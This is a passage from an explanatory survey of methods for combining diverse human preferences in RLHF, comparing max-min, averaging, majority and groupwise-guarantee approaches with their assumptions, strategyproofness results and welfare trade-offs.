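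Under max-min, a hostile group of annotators can block every improvement for everyone else. Suppose three people always choose a third policy, which gives everyone else no gain over the reference model. Because they never contradict themselves, a Bradley–Terry model infers very large gaps, for example gains of −10 for policies 1 and 2 and +10 for the third. The lowest gains for the three policies are then −10, −10 and 0, so max-min picks the third. Measuring gains limits the damage, because the reference model is always available and gives everyone a gain of zero. If the reward models are accurate, no honest group ends up worse off than under the reference model. MaxMin-RLHF compares raw rewards instead of gains, so it lacks this guarantee.

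Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, meaning that an annotator can sometimes get a better result by lying. Averaging is not strategyproof either. In one of their examples, the first annotator's true rewards for responses A and B are 0.5 and 0.75, and the second annotator's are 0.5 and 0. A has the higher average, so it wins. If the first annotator instead reports a reward of 0 for A, B wins, and that annotator gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. Their most severe result, in which a single annotator makes the policy almost arbitrarily bad, concerns a method that maximises average reward.

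They also show that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method, meaning one in which no annotator can gain by lying, can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. Their compromise estimates each annotator's reward parameters and takes the median of each parameter across annotators. Under an extra assumption about the available policies, the gain from lying shrinks as each annotator supplies more labels. But if 80 people share one set of parameters and 20 share another, every median equals the majority's value. The 20 then have no influence, whether they are hostile or sincere, and it may not be possible to tell which from the labels.

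### A guarantee for every group

Raising the worst-off group's result can leave every other group with much less than it could have had. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead compare each group's result with the best it could get from a single policy chosen just for that group. Groups can overlap, so one person might count as a woman, a parent and a coffee expert.

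Their method, GLHF, works on one prompt with a fixed list of $m$ responses. It keeps a set of response probabilities for each group. In each round, a user arrives, and the method mixes the probabilities of all the user's groups and collects a single comparison from them. It then shifts each of those groups' probabilities towards responses that win, and increases a group's influence on the mix if the group's own probabilities would have done better than the mix. The final policy averages the mixes from all rounds and can give different users different responses.

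After $T$ comparisons, no fixed policy can beat this one within a group by more than a margin of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{T\,p_g}},$$

where $p_g$ is the group's share of users, leaving out constants and logarithms. A group with 1% of users has a margin about ten times as large as the whole population's. The guarantee relies only on comparisons, so a constant added to a group's rewards does not affect it.

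The researchers measure welfare by distortion, which is a group's average reward under its own best fixed policy divided by its reward under the trained policy. Lower distortion is better. They ran their tests on comparisons simulated from two sets of ratings. In the first, 3,369 people rated four coffees. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?"

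| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Nash learning looks for one policy that no other policy beats on average across the population. For the worst-served coffee group, it did worse than serving coffees at random, because it raised average welfare while making several groups worse off. The gains from GLHF are large compared with the reported error, but the researchers chose the coffee groups after looking at part of the data. GLHF also requires each user's group memberships when it answers, and nobody has shown that it works for training a whole language model.

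### When nobody knows the groups

MaxMin-RLHF finds groups by clustering annotators, which requires several labels from each person. Suppose two groups have opposite preferences, and members of each follow their group's preference 70% of the time. Even with perfect reward models, one label puts a person in the wrong group 30% of the time. Nine labels per person reduce this error rate to 10%, and 19 labels reduce it to 3%. With 80 people in one group, 20 in the other and nine labels each, about 8 members of the larger group join the smaller cluster and 2 members of the smaller group leave it. Nearly a third of the people in the smaller cluster then belong to the larger group. Chakraborty and colleagues' clustering placed every user correctly by the fourth round, but the groups were equal in size and the annotators were simulated.

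Park and colleagues avoid fixed groups by giving each person their own reward function. A shared model reduces a response to $k$ features, and person $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(y) = \theta_{i1}\psi_1(y) + \dots + \theta_{ik}\psi_k(y),$$

where $\psi$ stands for the shared features and $\theta_i$ for that person's weights. Training estimates both together. Errors in the features shrink as labels accumulate from everyone, but errors in a person's weights shrink only with that person's own labels. A new user needs only a new set of weights. When people supply too few labels even for this, Park and colleagues suggest learning one reward per cluster, which reduces random error but ignores differences within the cluster.

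In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) uses the same kind of personal reward to let a "jury" choose among candidate responses. Each juror's reward model ranks the candidates, and a voting rule picks the winner. The main rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, so near-identical responses do not split the vote. As values change, new people label a small set of comparisons and join the jury, but the features stay fixed, so the jury could never learn a value that the old features do not capture.

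Keeping preferences separate does not by itself protect a minority. If 80 of 100 jurors rank the same response first, it wins under instant-runoff voting however the other 20 rank the responses. Freedman's demonstration used simulated annotators with sixteenth-, twentieth- and twenty-first-century moral values, so it does not show how well the jury represents real people.

| Method | Information needed | Labels per person | Assumption that remains |
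|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Who gave each label; number of groups | Enough to place each person | One reward per cluster |
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Group of each label and each user | One is enough | One reward per group |
| GLHF | All groups of each user | One | None for comparisons; similar tastes for the strongest welfare guarantee |
| Park and colleagues' personal rewards | Who gave each label | More as the number of features grows | One stable reward per person, built from shared features |
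| Freedman's jury | Who gave each label | About ten for a new person, in a study Freedman cites | The same, with features that never change |

Except for GLHF, the group methods still assume homogeneity within each group. In Ramesh and colleagues' training data, each country's most popular survey answer counts as the preferred one, so a large minority within Egypt or Japan has no influence. Learning a separate reward for each person removes the assumption that people agree, but a standard Bradley–Terry fit still models everyone's errors the same way. *MixDPO* (2026) relaxes the related assumption that every comparison expresses an equally strong preference by learning a distribution of strengths.

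*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) tries to do without group labels by estimating the groups' shares from pairwise data alone. According to the paper, this problem is inherently ill-conditioned, meaning that very different estimates can fit the data almost equally well.

### Max-min, majority or average?

Developers who pool everyone's labels are already applying a rule for combining preferences, though few state it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that max-min and similar methods make that rule more explicit, but warns that some of this work has appeared only in preprints.

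Chakraborty and colleagues base their case for max-min on the egalitarian principle that a society should improve the position of its worst-off members. A high average does little for a person whom the model serves badly. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) adds that the averaging objective itself disadvantages minorities before anyone uses the model, so later fixes leave the cause in place. Its evidence comes from controlled data with fixed clusters and covers only the reward model.

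The average counts every person equally, takes account of how much each one gains or loses, and does not depend on the unknown constants. However, it cannot be determined from anonymous labels, people can exaggerate, and small gains for many can mask large losses for a few.

Majority voting does not require measuring how strongly people prefer an option, and when there are only two options, a minority cannot overturn a united majority. But it does not account for how much the minority loses.

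Some rules lie between the average and max-min. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses a family of welfare functions with one parameter, $\gamma$, for aversion to inequality. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives the average, one gives the product of people's utilities, and infinity gives max-min. With the usual formula for such a family, the preferred policy in the original example changes from policy 1 to policy 2 at a $\gamma$ of about 1.9.

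*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes another option, maximising the average welfare of the worst-off fraction of the population. This rule favours policy 2 if the fraction is below 35%. If the smaller group were one person in a hundred, the fraction would have to be below 1.75%, so it is much harder for a tiny group to control the outcome under this rule than under max-min.

Developers also have to decide whose preferences to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) allocates a limited labelling budget using a welfare objective that gives subgroups different weights. In one of its examples, once aversion to inequality is strong enough, the max-min allocation is best regardless of the weights. A developer using a pure max-min rule therefore cannot prioritise a particular group by giving it more weight.

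When different users can get different answers, the developer has less need to choose among these aims. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains separate reward models for particular countries instead of looking for one compromise. Each model still needs a rule for combining people's preferences within its country.
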